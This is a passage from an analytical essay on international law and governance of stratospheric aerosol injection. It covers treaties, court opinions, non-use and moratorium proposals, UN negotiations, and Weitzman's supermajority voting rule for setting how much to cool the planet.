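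It goes further in tone, and a text that parties have adopted by consensus again after 14 years is harder to dismiss as an accident. But urging parties to follow guidance doesn't make it a duty. The next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, adopted nearly 50 decisions. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists protected areas, invasive species and synthetic biology among the main scientific topics, but not geoengineering. The United States, one of the two states best able to act alone, has never joined the convention.

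### Weapons, the sea and the ozone layer

The 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) arose partly from alarm at American attempts to alter the monsoon during the Vietnam War. It prohibits military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques to harm another party to the treaty, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Stratospheric aerosol injection would easily count as such a technique, but a government trying to cool the planet does not intend the drought it may cause. Some lawyers argue that wilful disregard of the harm would be enough to make the use hostile. Martin and Moore find this uncertain, and the treaty expressly exempts peaceful uses.

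ENMOD applies more directly to the rivalry that worries Möller and Young. A state that injected aerosols to damage an enemy's harvest would break the treaty, but one that only threatened to might not, since it bans use. Complaints go to the Security Council, where the states most capable of breaking the treaty have a veto.

The London Protocol, a treaty on dumping at sea, shows what binding control of geoengineering could look like. In 2013 its parties adopted an amendment that would prohibit listed kinds of marine geoengineering unless a national authority had assessed the project as genuine research and issued a permit. The only activity listed so far is ocean fertilisation, adding nutrients so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. To take effect, the amendment needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which meant 37 of the 55 parties in 2024. *Marine geoengineering*, from the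 International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, lists nine acceptances as of 2025. The IMO reports that the parties have drawn up a work plan to win more.

Even if it entered into force, the amendment would bind only the states that had accepted it. It concerns material that people place in the sea, which would at best be an awkward description of sulphate that falls into the ocean a year or two after its release in the stratosphere. Twelve years after governments agreed on the text, only nine of them had accepted it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a quick treaty on SAI.

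The ozone treaties have stronger means of enforcement. The 1985 Vienna Convention obliges its parties to take appropriate measures against activities likely to harm people or the environment by modifying the ozone layer. A sulphate programme could breach that duty, though the convention sets no limit on sulphur. The 1987 Montreal Protocol contains the detailed controls. It phases out listed chemicals and provides for trade restrictions and other penalties. Sulphur dioxide is not listed because it does little to the ozone layer when released near the ground.

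Martin and Moore think the parties to the Montreal Protocol could add stratospheric sulphates easily and quickly, which seems optimistic. The parties can tighten limits on chemicals already listed by a vote that binds them all, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. A government planning to use SAI could decline to ratify. A ban on sulphates would also not cover other particles, such as those Stardust designed to spare the ozone layer.

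The treaties on sulphur pollution in Europe and North America deal with emissions at ground level and in the lower atmosphere, and Martin and Moore find nothing in them that would constrain SAI either.

### The climate treaties

Neither the 1992 UN climate convention nor the Paris Agreement mentions geoengineering, and both supporters and opponents can cite the two treaties. The convention aims to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". Stratospheric aerosol injection would not reduce those concentrations, and an opponent could call it another dangerous interference. A supporter would point to the Paris Agreement, which sets a temperature goal and encourages adaptation. Both treaties also call on governments to cooperate and to limit harm from their own climate measures, which counts against acting over other countries'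 objections.

The University of Amsterdam group rejects the argument that a government could meet the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C goal by using aerosols to hold temperatures down. The parties to the agreement have adopted the IPCC's description of 1.5 °C pathways as those with no or limited overshoot. The group concludes that a high overshoot masked by aerosols would fail to meet the goal, even if measured warming were 1.5 °C. This is a fair reading of what governments agreed to pursue, but it doesn't settle what a government may do once others have missed the target, which is when it would be tempted to use SAI.

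Nobody could penalise a party under the Paris Agreement, because its compliance committee can only offer help. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, and its government has announced that it will also leave the 1992 UN climate convention.

### What the courts have said about climate

Three international courts have given advisory opinions on climate change: the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in May 2024, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice in July 2025. A request to the African Court was still pending in August 2026, according to IGSD's textbook supplement, *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026). Advisory opinions do not bind states as a judgment would, but governments and other courts give them great weight.

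All three courts dealt with the emissions that cause warming, so their bearing on SAI is mostly indirect. The law of the sea tribunal came closest to addressing it. States that act against marine pollution must not turn one type of pollution into another, and the tribunal said that marine geoengineering would be unlawful if it did this. It had already classed the heat that greenhouse gases add to the ocean as pollution. An opponent could argue that a state that masked this heat with sulphur had replaced one type of pollution with another, because some of the sulphur would end up in the sea. No one knows how much sulphur would have to reach the water before a judge agreed.

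The ICJ unanimously held that duties to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases, including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, are owed to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. If the same holds for aerosols, which seems likely since they alter the same climate system, a state could complain about a programme without first showing damage to its own territory. The Court also said that the test linking a wrongful act to climate damage is flexible enough to be workable. That makes proof a little easier, but it doesn't solve the problem of jurisdiction.

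The *ICJ AO Litigation Notes Digest* (2026), from the environmental law charity ClientEarth, includes a note on using the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion to challenge speculative or harmful climate interventions.

The same opinion could help a state that wanted to deploy. Sourgens, in *Appraisal of the International Court of Justice's Climate Advisory Opinion*, reads the Court as leaving the choice of technologies to governments. Martin and Moore cite earlier work in which he argues that a state that had met its Paris obligations could be legally justified in acting alone. A hot country with low emissions might also argue that the large emitters had broken the law first. But the law on countermeasures (normally unlawful acts that a state may take in response to a wrong) allows them only against the wrongdoer, and aerosols would reach every country, including those that had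 done no wrong. A plea of necessity fails if the act seriously harms another state's essential interests, so the dispute would again be about rainfall.

### Could other states lawfully attack the programme?

A state that used force to stop another's aerosol programme would need either the Security Council's approval, which a veto would probably block, or a valid claim of self-defence. The Council would have the power to act, since it treated the Ebola epidemic as a threat to peace in 2014. Self-defence would be hard to claim, because the International Court of Justice has reserved that right for victims of the gravest uses of force.

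A state that attacked the operator before the aerosols had done any damage would also need a right of preventive self-defence, which international lawyers reject almost unanimously. Martin and Moore expect some governments to justify force by analogy with humanitarian intervention instead. These governments would argue that if outsiders may use force to stop a government from abusing its own people, they may surely do so to stop one from harming people elsewhere. Most states have never accepted humanitarian intervention, and the operator could use the same reasoning to defend its flights as protecting people from lethal heat.

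International law prohibits bombing the airfields used for aerosol flights more clearly than it prohibits the flights. Martin and Moore doubt that the law would stop a powerful state from attacking if it were frightened enough. They cite the invasion of Iraq as an example of governments acting on a legal theory that others had rejected.

### Bans within countries

National law can threaten individuals with fines and prison, which treaties so far have not done. Mexico's environment ministry and science council announced in January 2023 that the government would prohibit solar geoengineering experiments, and cited the biodiversity decision in support. The decision's guidance thus had some effect, although prosecutors cannot enforce a ministry's announcement without legislation or regulations.

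In the United States, individual states have passed the bans. In 2024, Tennessee prohibited releasing substances into the atmosphere to affect temperature, weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar laws in 2025. Offenders in Florida face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Federal law, through a 1971 act, has mainly required private operators to report weather modification to the government. In July 2025, a member of Congress introduced a bill to make such releases a federal crime.

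These laws would stop a company such as Make Sunsets from operating in the states that have them, but they would do little to restrain the country in the example. A US state cannot normally regulate the federal government's own operations, and no country's ban applies to foreign aircraft over the high seas. Bans would matter more if they spread among countries in the tropics and subtropics, because most operators would need an airfield in at least one of them. The host government would also be answerable under the no-harm rule for flights from its territory.

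### Does the law already rule it out?

Martin and Moore conclude that existing law would do little to stop a state from acting alone. The Amsterdam group concludes that the law already points to non-use, because precaution, as the group understands it, is part of the care that states owe one another. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Martin and Moore are predicting what a determined government would do, while the Amsterdam group is describing what it ought to do. Martin and Moore also agree that precaution counts against deployment, though they accept that reasonable people may read the principle the other way.

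The evidence favours Martin and Moore's prediction. No body can compel a great power to follow the binding rules, and the rules that address geoengineering most directly are not binding. A weaker state would have more to fear from the countries its programme wronged, which could lawfully respond with trade measures that would otherwise breach their agreements.

The Amsterdam reading is right that a government could not lawfully start without an assessment or any consultation, but a complete prohibition is harder to find. The 2010 decision applies "until" the science is adequate, ENMOD protects peaceful uses, and the ILC asks for prudence in large-scale modification of the atmosphere. Their drafters seem to have thought that states might one day lawfully use geoengineering under certain conditions. The duty of care also varies with circumstances, so a programme that would be reckless in a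 world still cutting its emissions might seem more defensible to a judge in a much hotter one.

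## Should states agree not to use it?

Existing law doesn't clearly forbid stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), so some governments and many scholars want states to agree not to use it. A moratorium would pause deployment, and states could lift it after a fixed period or once they had met agreed conditions. The proposed non-use agreement would go further by committing its members never to deploy solar geoengineering and to stop developing it.

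Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht University, and 15 other scholars proposed the non-use agreement in January 2022. More than 600 academics now support it. In the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, an open letter, the campaigners ask governments to make five commitments:

- to stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology, at home or through international institutions;
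- to ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction;
- to refuse patents, including patents on supporting technology such as the conversion of aircraft;
- not to deploy technology that others have developed;
- to object when international bodies treat solar geoengineering as a policy option, including in assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

Members could still study the atmosphere and the climate, and the agreement could exempt local methods that pose little risk to other regions, such as making surfaces more reflective. Refusing patents would make the business less attractive to investors, which matters for a company like Stardust that hopes to sell its own particle. It wouldn't stop anyone from using a method, since a patent only lets its owner exclude others.

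### The case for a ban

In *Solar Geoengineering*, Biermann and colleagues argue for a non-use agreement mainly because no existing body could fairly decide where to inject the aerosols, how much to cool, for how long, and who pays for any harm. They think consulting the poorest countries would not be enough, because those countries are the most exposed to mistakes. The most vulnerable countries would need a collective veto, and states with the technology would have to hand control of it to an international institution.

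Biermann and colleagues find no existing institution suitable. The UN General Assembly gives each country one vote, but it can't enforce its decisions, and the United States and Russia would be unlikely to let it control the technology. UNEP has a limited mandate. The Security Council has enforcement powers but can't use them against its five permanent members, and Biermann and colleagues think it lacks the legitimacy to govern the world's temperature.

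This is a good argument against relying on present institutions, though states might build a new one. The same distrust would make a ban hard to enforce against a great power. But a ban would require less cooperation, because governments would not have to agree on a dose and keep agreeing on adjustments for decades, as they would to run a programme together.

The campaigners also fear that energy companies and oil-dependent states would use the prospect of cooling to delay emission cuts, as industry has used other technical promises. Wiener and colleagues' mixed findings don't settle this, because they largely concern how people respond to the idea, and lobbyists and finance ministers may respond differently.

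Campaigners want a ban now because research builds careers, companies and budgets that depend on the technology having a future. The field is still small. The Centre for Future Generations' *From moratorium to mandate* estimates that solar geoengineering receives about €2 of every €10,000 spent on research worldwide, and that the EU has spent less than €7 million on SAI research in more than a decade. Stardust alone has raised many times that amount. If commercial interests make restraint harder, a ban will be harder to agree later. The Centre, however, uses its figures to argue that Europe needs more public research so that it doesn't depend on other people's conclusions.

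### Whom would a ban restrain?

A non-use agreement would bind only the states that joined. Biermann and colleagues propose starting with a coalition of like-minded governments and argue that even a partial agreement would send a strong message to researchers and companies.

The five-country example shows the limits of such a coalition. Suppose the only alternative to a ban is that E cools the planet by 1.0 °C. With λ = 3/4, A, B, C and D all lose less from no cooling than from 1.0 °C, so all four would sign. E would refuse, and it is the only country whose signature would change the outcome. If the alternative were instead an agreed 0.2 °C, only A would still prefer the ban. A country's support for a ban therefore depends on how likely it thinks a moderate joint decision is, which is why the argument about institutions matters.

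A coalition could still obstruct a country like E if it needed foreign help. Horton and colleagues found that only ten states have companies able to build the fleet, and most operators would need airfields abroad. The five commitments don't expressly cover supplying aircraft or lending airfields to a foreign programme, although drafters could easily add both.

A ban on deployment would be easy to verify, because nobody could hide the thousands of flights that even a slow global programme needs. Development would be hard to police, since laboratory work on particles is much easier to hide. Campaigners cite the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons as a precedent, but the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large weapons programme for years afterwards. They also cite bans on mining in Antarctica and on chemicals that destroy ozone. Those activities are easier to observe or to trace through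 trade, so these bans are better guides to a ban on deployment than to one on development.

### What would happen to research?

The main scholarly reply to the campaign for non-use is *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024), by Edward Parson, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and four co-authors, including Simon Nicholson of American University. They argue that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future governments of knowledge they might need to protect people and ecosystems. They would govern research separately from deployment, assess the technology alongside the risks of warming, and treat favourable and unfavourable results alike. The campaigners are alarmed that the topic is becoming respectable, but Parson and his co-authors see this as a way to get it properly assessed and regulated.

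The campaigners reply that they would restrict only the development of a technology, and that bans on biological and chemical weapons never stopped progress in biology or chemistry. But the boundary between research and development is unclear. For example, a computer simulation of injection at 15° North could count as climate science or as design work for a programme. A signatory who defends the proposal in Legal Planet's *Should there be a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering* (2023) concedes that the funding clause is "perhaps too easily understood or portrayed" as a wider ban on research. The commitment to object to IPCC assessments is harder to defend on these grounds, since an assessment only summarises existing research for governments and doesn't develop any technology.

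In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, their 2026 response to UNEP, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and other campaigners argue that the most important risks are political, and that better models of particles can't determine who should control the temperature or what recourse injured countries should have. They add that some "research" amounts to learning by doing on the way to deployment.

Supporters of a non-use agreement are right that no experiment can settle who decides, but research has also helped opponents of deployment. Haywood and colleagues' simulations of drought in the Sahel gave African governments a specific reason to object to injection in the northern hemisphere alone. A state that had funded no such research would have to rely on an operator's assurances.

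McLaren and Corry (2025) propose a compromise in which states agree not to deploy. They think the permissive approach of doing the science first has failed, and that such a deal might make responsible research possible. Many people who distrust experiments do so because they expect deployment to follow, so a credible promise might reassure them. It would do less to reassure those who think the research itself makes deployment more likely.

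### Would a moratorium be easier?

A moratorium on deployment avoids some of these problems because it does not have to restrict research. Susan Biniaz, a former US climate negotiator, and Daniel Bodansky, a law professor, still oppose one in *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* (Just Security, May 2025). They consider deployment premature but object to a moratorium as the way to prevent it.

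A moratorium would be hard to agree on because its supporters have different aims. Some want to stop the technology for good, others want time to write rules, and others hope to reassure the public so that research can proceed. Those who want to stop it would make the moratorium hard to lift, while those who want to protect research would prefer one that expired after a few years. Supporters would also disagree about whether to bind companies and about where research ends and deployment begins.

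Biniaz and Bodansky also think the moratorium would fail to restrain the states it is mainly aimed at. States that wanted to keep the option open would demand weak terms or stay out, and those that accepted strong terms would be the least likely to act recklessly.

If states agreed to a pause, they might find it hard to end. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to pause commercial whaling until it had assessed whale stocks, and the pause has become a de facto ban. Many people likewise describe the non-binding 2010 biodiversity decision as a moratorium. In *SRM moratoria*, an episode of the podcast Reviewer 2 does geoengineering, Bodansky discussed the danger that a moratorium on SAI would become a proxy for a permanent ban.

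Critics of a moratorium expect the word "moratorium" to stigmatise research and push some of it out of public view. Negotiations could take years, and scientists might have to wait for the result.

One proposed alternative is for governments, funders and researchers each to declare that deployment is premature, without negotiating when that might change. A government could reinforce this by requiring a public register of experiments, and environmental assessments for the larger ones. It could also cap the size of its experiments, or limit its research to a stated purpose, such as offsetting the warming that appears when countries clean up sulphur pollution.

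The whaling moratorium supports their arguments about both duration and participation, since Norway never accepted it and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting. But the moratorium ended most commercial whaling, so a moratorium can have a large effect without binding the states most eager to continue.

Biniaz and Bodansky concede that their own proposal wouldn't stop an irresponsible state, but they go too far in saying that nothing else would either. Horton suggested that governments could agree in advance on a joint response to unilateral deployment. An explicit moratorium would help them do so by specifying what counts as a breach. If states instead separately declared that deployment is "premature", any of them would be free to announce later that the time had come.

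The non-use campaigners address similar objections in their response to UNEP, without mentioning Biniaz and Bodansky. They deny suppressing discussion and say their proposal has enlivened it. They would also regard a lasting stigma, or a moratorium that proved hard to lift, as a success.

### Two failed resolutions at the UN Environment Assembly

Switzerland first brought the subject to the UN Environment Assembly in 2019, with a draft that asked UNEP to assess geoengineering and options for governing it. Duncan McLaren (2024), who observed the talks with Olaf Corry, reports in *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted the IPCC to do any assessment and to treat carbon removal separately from reflecting sunlight. The United States also resisted attempts by Bolivia and the EU to stress precaution and forms of knowledge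 other than science. Biermann and colleagues name Brazil as a third opponent. Switzerland withdrew the draft, and UNEP later commissioned an expert report on its own initiative.

In August 2023, African environment ministers called for "a global governance mechanism for non-use" of solar geoengineering. That November, the European Parliament asked the European Commission and EU governments to initiate a non-use agreement.

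Switzerland tried again in February 2024. Its new draft covered only solar geoengineering and would have had UNEP appoint an expert group to report on the science, risks, benefits, ethics and control of the technology. Biermann and Aarti Gupta, who both helped to start the non-use campaign, describe the ten days of talks in *A paradigm shift*. The main groups wanted different things:

| Group | What it wanted | What it opposed |
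|---|---|---|
| African states, led by Djibouti | A store of existing information about risks, and recognition of their call for non-use | An expert group, and any wording that might legitimise development |
| United States, with Saudi Arabia and Japan | A scientific process under the World Climate Research Programme | A UNEP assessment covering governance, ethics or security |
| European Union, with Norway | A broad assessment and an explicit reference to precaution | A narrowly scientific assessment |

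Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported the African position. Britain, Canada and Australia took positions between those of the EU and the United States. India was more sympathetic than the United States to the original Swiss plan. China and Russia mostly stayed quiet, although Russia joined the United States in resisting access to security assessments.

The negotiators argued over single words. The United States wanted the text to mention "potential benefits", but African states and many others would accept only a mention of risks. One delegate from a developing country objected even to calling the risks "potential" and wanted "unacceptable" instead.

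The assembly works by consensus, so Switzerland kept cutting its draft. The final compromise asked UNEP only for a paper on options for setting up a store of information. African delegates couldn't accept a role for the World Meteorological Organization or a reference to new "activities". The Americans opposed collecting governments' views before neutral scientific information was available. They also found the passage on precaution too strong, while African, Pacific and other delegates found it too weak. Switzerland withdrew the draft.

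McLaren puts much of the blame on the United States, which he thinks wanted to keep its freedom to act. Horton, in comments for SRM360's *African Ministers Reject SRM*, calls the African group's firmness a key reason for the withdrawal, though not the only one. Both accounts fit the last draft, which each side rejected for its own reasons. We can learn little about deployment itself from the failure, because no delegation asked for permission to deploy and the talks broke down over who should gather facts and which facts mattered.

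### The African call and the European moratorium

In December 2024, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deployment. According to Climate Home News' *EU should push for global deal to curb solar geoengineering, advisors say*, they also wanted the EU to "proactively negotiate" a global regime and push to prevent deployment, while allowing limited outdoor research. The same month, the German Environment Agency rejected the technology even as an emergency option and supported an international non-use agreement.

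African ministers strengthened their position in July 2025, at a meeting with delegates from 53 countries, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–18 July 2025* (2025). They declared their "unequivocal rejection" of stratospheric aerosol injection and called for a non-use agreement and a supporting UN General Assembly resolution. The texts, reproduced in the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Statements of Public Agencies*, show that the ministers were also reacting to UNEP, whose director had invited governments to consider a resolution on protecting the stratosphere. The ministers wanted to keep solar geoengineering out of that resolution.

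The ministers did not call for a ban on research, funding or patents, so their "non-use agreement" may be much narrower than Biermann's, despite the shared name. Parson told SRM360 that the name had been "captured" by the broader proposal. He also doubted that the ministers had given the matter serious attention, since it was one of 63 resolutions in their declaration and two campaign groups had celebrated the wording nearly two weeks before the ministers finalised it. Campaigners clearly had some influence. But African diplomats had already defended non-use through ten days of difficult talks in 2024, so it seems unlikely that the 2025 text was an oversight.

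The next session of the UN Environment Assembly, in December 2025, took no decision on the subject, and no government submitted a draft. It passed 11 resolutions on other matters (United Nations, 2025). *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM* (Hassan and Thompson, 2025) describes a tense meeting at which governments failed, for the first time, to adopt the negotiated summary of UNEP's main report on the state of the environment.

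Hassan and Thompson, who work for the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, also spoke to civil society and youth groups there. Some wanted non-use or a moratorium, and many wanted to learn more before deciding. One representative said, "Not talking about it doesn't stop it from being decided somewhere else." The conversations were informal, but they suggest that opposing deployment is often compatible with wanting research.

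On 21 April 2026, EU governments adopted the main recommendation of the Commission's advisers as foreign policy. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy* (2026), they called for a moratorium on deployment and full application of the precautionary principle, and said they would keep discussing international rules, including rules for research. The conclusions are a political statement and set no end date or conditions for lifting the moratorium. Leaving these out postpones the dispute Biniaz and Bodansky predicted.

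### UNEP's working paper of May 2026

UNEP's paper on solar radiation modification (SRM) is subtitled "Scientific evidence does not support SRM as a viable climate solution". In the summary of findings, which de Richter (2026) posted to an online discussion group, UNEP says the technology is not ready for use and its safety and effectiveness are deeply uncertain. But UNEP also asks for a "limited scientific inquiry", with regionally led research that includes the social sciences and is subject to global oversight.

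People on both sides noticed the mismatch. Campaigners for a non-use agreement welcomed the finding but complained that UNEP had not called for such an agreement, which they consider the obvious conclusion. Several experts interviewed for SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* praised the body of the paper but objected to its subtitle. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work UNEP cites, thinks the major assessments support only the claim that there is too little evidence to justify deployment. He fears that African scientists will lose funding if governments conclude that the technology doesn't work.

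Quagraine's distinction fits the evidence better than the subtitle does. Climate models consistently show that SAI would cool the planet, but their results differ on many of its other effects. UNEP had better support for saying that the method isn't ready. Whether it is "viable" also depends on which risks governments will accept, as Janos Pasztor told SRM360. The working paper is preliminary and does not bind any government.

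### Where states stand now

| States | Position |
|---|---|
| African states, through their environment ministers | Reject solar geoengineering and want a non-use agreement (2025) |
| Vanuatu | Supports non-use; told the International Court of Justice that developing or using the technology conflicts with existing law (2024) |
| Colombia, Fiji, Mexico and Pakistan | Backed the African position at the UN Environment Assembly (2024); Mexico also announced a ban on experiments |
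| The 27 EU members | Want a moratorium on deployment and are open to rules for research (2026) |
| United States | No official position on deployment; opposed a UNEP assessment of governance (2024) |
| China and Russia | No clear position on deployment |
| India | No clear position on deployment; a government think tank is studying the risks and possible rules (2026) |

The newest sign of interest from a country that might want cooling comes from India, where the think tank NITI Aayog set up a working group because of persistent extreme heat, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026).

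Gupta counts close to sixty countries of the Global South that have spoken out against solar geoengineering, which matches Africa's 54 UN members plus the five countries that backed them in 2024. With the EU's 27 members, about 86 of the UN's 193 members have opposed deployment, at least for now. That is 11 short of a majority of the General Assembly, though a resolution needs only a majority of those voting. But the EU has endorsed a pause, not the non-use agreement, and an Assembly resolution would not be binding.

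Of the ten states that Horton and colleagues think could build the aircraft, only France and Germany have endorsed a moratorium, through the EU, and none has joined the call for non-use. African governments have more influence over airfields than over aircraft. Russia's present access to suitable bases depends partly on its forces in Africa, and governments that reject the technology could refuse to let Russia use their bases.

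## How could a joint decision to deploy be made?

Governments that wanted to allow cooling without letting each country act alone would need a way to agree on how much to cool and to change that amount later. Weitzman proposed a supermajority rule in which any increase in cooling would need three-quarters of the votes, while any decrease would need only one quarter. He proved that, under his assumptions, the vote would settle on the amount of cooling with the lowest total loss.

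### Why the vote finds the lowest total loss

In Weitzman's model, each person loses λ for every degree of cooling above the amount they want and 1 − λ for every degree below it. Suppose an assembly considers adding a very small amount of cooling, d, and a share s of the world's people want more cooling than they have now.

- People who want more each lose (1 − λ)d less than before.
- Everyone else already has enough, so each of them loses λd more.
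- The average loss therefore changes by λd(1 − s) − (1 − λ)ds, which simplifies to d(λ − s).

A small increase in cooling lowers the average loss only if s, the share of people who want more cooling, is greater than λ. If an increase needs more than a share λ of the votes, the assembly will approve a small one when it lowers the average loss and reject it otherwise. If a share t of people have more cooling than they want, a small cut of d changes the average loss by d(1 − λ − t), so the cut helps only if t is greater than 1 − λ. With λ = 3/4, that threshold is one quarter of the votes.

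If no small change improves on a level of cooling, no large change does either. Anyone who already has enough cooling would oppose a big increase as well as a small one, so a big increase can't win more votes than a small one. Each person's loss keeps growing as cooling moves away from the amount they prefer, so the total loss has a single lowest point.

The table applies two voting rules to the five-country example, in which A to E want 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 °C.

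| Current cooling | Share wanting more | Share wanting less | Three-quarters rule | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 80% | 0% | Increase | Increase |
| 0.2 °C | 60% | 20% | Stay | Increase |
| 0.4 °C | 40% | 40% | Reduce | Stay |
| 0.6 °C | 20% | 60% | Reduce | Reduce |
| 1.0 °C | 0% | 80% | Reduce | Reduce |

Under the three-quarters rule, the assembly chooses 0.2 °C of cooling, where the total loss is 0.50, compared with 2.10 if E acts alone. Under a simple majority, it chooses 0.4 °C, which would be the best amount if people minded too much and too little cooling equally. Each rule leads to the same amount whether the assembly starts with no cooling or with E's 1.0 °C already in place.

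The low threshold for reductions is essential. If a cut also needed three-quarters of the votes, any amount between 0.2 and 0.6 °C could not be reduced once it was in place. At 0.6 °C, for example, only A, B and C would vote for less, and they have 60 per cent of the votes.

Weitzman also points out that under the voting rule, no country or group of countries can gain by misstating the amount it prefers. If the assembly instead averaged the five preferences, it would choose 0.44 °C, and E could raise that to 0.84 °C by claiming to want 3 °C. Under the voting rule, E's claim would change nothing, because E would still cast one vote for more cooling.

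### Whose votes, and whose caution?

Weitzman suggests giving each country votes in proportion to its population. If E had three times as many people as each of the others, it would hold three of the seven votes. D and E together would then have 57 per cent, enough to move the simple-majority result from 0.4 to 0.6 °C. The three-quarters result would stay at 0.2 °C, because C, D and E together would have only 71 per cent. E would need more than four times the population of each other country to change it. A high threshold therefore protects the others from a large, eager country unless that country is very large.

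Who could block an increase depends on how votes are weighted. At a workshop described in the Center for Global Security Research's *Anticipating Future Debates On Climate Intervention*, some participants wanted the United States to lead in setting the rules and others wanted one vote for each country. With one vote each, African governments, which have already rejected the technology, would hold 28 per cent of the votes and could block any increase under the three-quarters rule. Under Weitzman's weights, which are based on population, they would hold a little under a fifth of the votes and would need allies. India and China, with about 35 per cent between them, could block an increase together, and the United States would have about 4 per cent.

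The theorem also requires everyone to have the same λ, which Weitzman calls "a very strong assumption". If the three countries that want the most cooling, C, D and E, fear heat more than side effects and have λ = 0.4, while A and B keep λ = 0.75, the total loss is 0.99 at 0.2 °C and 0.93 at 0.4 °C, so 0.4 °C is better. But the three-quarters rule still gives 0.2 °C, because countries vote on whether they want more cooling, not on how badly they need it.

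The rule can be fixed in this case, because the same algebra shows that when countries have different values of λ, the right threshold is the average, here 0.54. Sixty per cent of the votes favour going above 0.2 °C, so the increase passes. Only 40 per cent favour going above 0.4 °C, so cooling stops at 0.4 °C.

However, this repair assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, since each person's two penalties add up to 1. A farmer who could lose a harvest has more at stake than an office worker who would notice only slightly cooler summers. The repair would also give countries a reason to lie again, because C, D and E could lower the threshold by understating their fear of side effects. Averaging is only one way to combine different attitudes to risk. If governments thought nobody should have to bear more risk than they would accept, they might use the most cautious country's λ, which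 would bring the answer back to 0.2 °C. Someone would have to decide how to weigh the countries' attitudes to risk before Weitzman's rule could find the best amount of cooling.

Weitzman suggests that a constitutional convention should choose λ well before anyone is ready to deploy, behind a "veil of ignorance", meaning that governments would not yet know which rule would favour them. That would be hard to arrange, because governments already know whether their countries are hot, like India, or cold, like Russia. In the five-country example, any threshold between 60 and 80 per cent gives 0.2 °C, so the exact choice matters less than one might expect. At exactly 80 per cent, which he mentions as a more cautious option, 0 and 0.2 °C are equally good.

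### Why would the keenest country accept the result?

Weitzman's assembly would have an executive to carry out its decisions and penalise countries that defied them, and a court to settle disputes. He admits he has no good answer to why countries would give up their freedom to act.

In the example, E and A would be reluctant to join. E loses 0.20 at 0.2 °C but nothing if it sets the temperature itself, so it would join only if it expected sanctions or other penalties for acting alone to exceed that loss. A loses 0.15 and would prefer a ban. B, C and D are better off with the assembly than with either a ban or E's free choice, so they would be its natural founders, but they have neither the strongest wish to cool the planet nor the strongest reason to stop it.

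In Lehmann's model of two opposed blocs, the most stable agreement aims for the temperature that the blocs would have reached by cooling and warming against each other, and saves them the effort. If that holds more widely, an assembly would be fragile if its decisions differed greatly from what its strongest members could impose. An assembly that gave the United States 4 per cent of the votes would probably have this problem. Lehmann also expects members to share the flying, because a country that did all of it would be more tempted to break the agreement.

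Weitzman argues that an agreement on cooling has one advantage over agreements to cut emissions, because cooling is so cheap that governments wouldn't first have to agree on who pays. That is true of the flights, but countries that expected to be harmed would probably want compensation.

### Which body could take the decision?

Biniaz and Bodansky (2020), in *Solar Climate Intervention*, looked for an existing international body that could both assess the science and decide whether to deploy. Such a body would have to weigh what they call "two safeties", the safety of the climate and the safety of the intervention. They found several bodies that could do part of the work but none that could do all of it.

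The IPCC could assess the evidence, but it does not make policy. The UN climate conferences deal with climate change, but they work by consensus and have sometimes been unable even to refer to the IPCC's findings. No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly can't bind anyone. The Montreal Protocol comes closest to both assessing evidence and making policy, because it has respected scientific panels and a record of businesslike decisions. However, its authority over the climate is doubtful, and Biniaz and Bodansky expect its meetings would become more political if it took on stratospheric aerosols.

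That leaves the Security Council, the only body that can bind every state, and new institutions. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can block cooling? | Who can start it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any state | All states together | Any state, if consent must be renewed; otherwise only all of them together |
| UN Security Council | Any of the five permanent members, or any seven of the 15 members | Nine members, if no permanent member objects | The same majority, unless the permission expires |
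| Weitzman's assembly | Countries with more than a quarter of the votes | Countries with three-quarters of the votes | Countries with a quarter of the votes |
| Open coalition | Members, under their own voting rule | The founders | Members, under their own voting rule |
| Expert body | The experts | The experts, within limits that governments set | The experts, or governments that withdraw their support |

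Requiring unanimity would block nearly every deployment, as the earlier calculation showed. It could also make a programme hard to end, because if every change needed unanimous consent, the state that benefited most could veto a decision to stop.

The Security Council can meet at short notice, so Biniaz and Bodansky think it might suit an emergency such as the collapse of an ice sheet. But any permanent member could veto a programme, or veto the withdrawal of permission once the Council had given it. The Council could avoid the second problem by making each permission expire after a few years. Paulo Artaxo, a physicist at the University of São Paulo, objects in Dialogue Earth's *Who should govern solar geoengineering* that nuclear powers dominate the Council and most countries would have no voice. Biniaz and Bodansky suggest consulting other states or letting them take part without a vote,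 but that would do little to address his objection.

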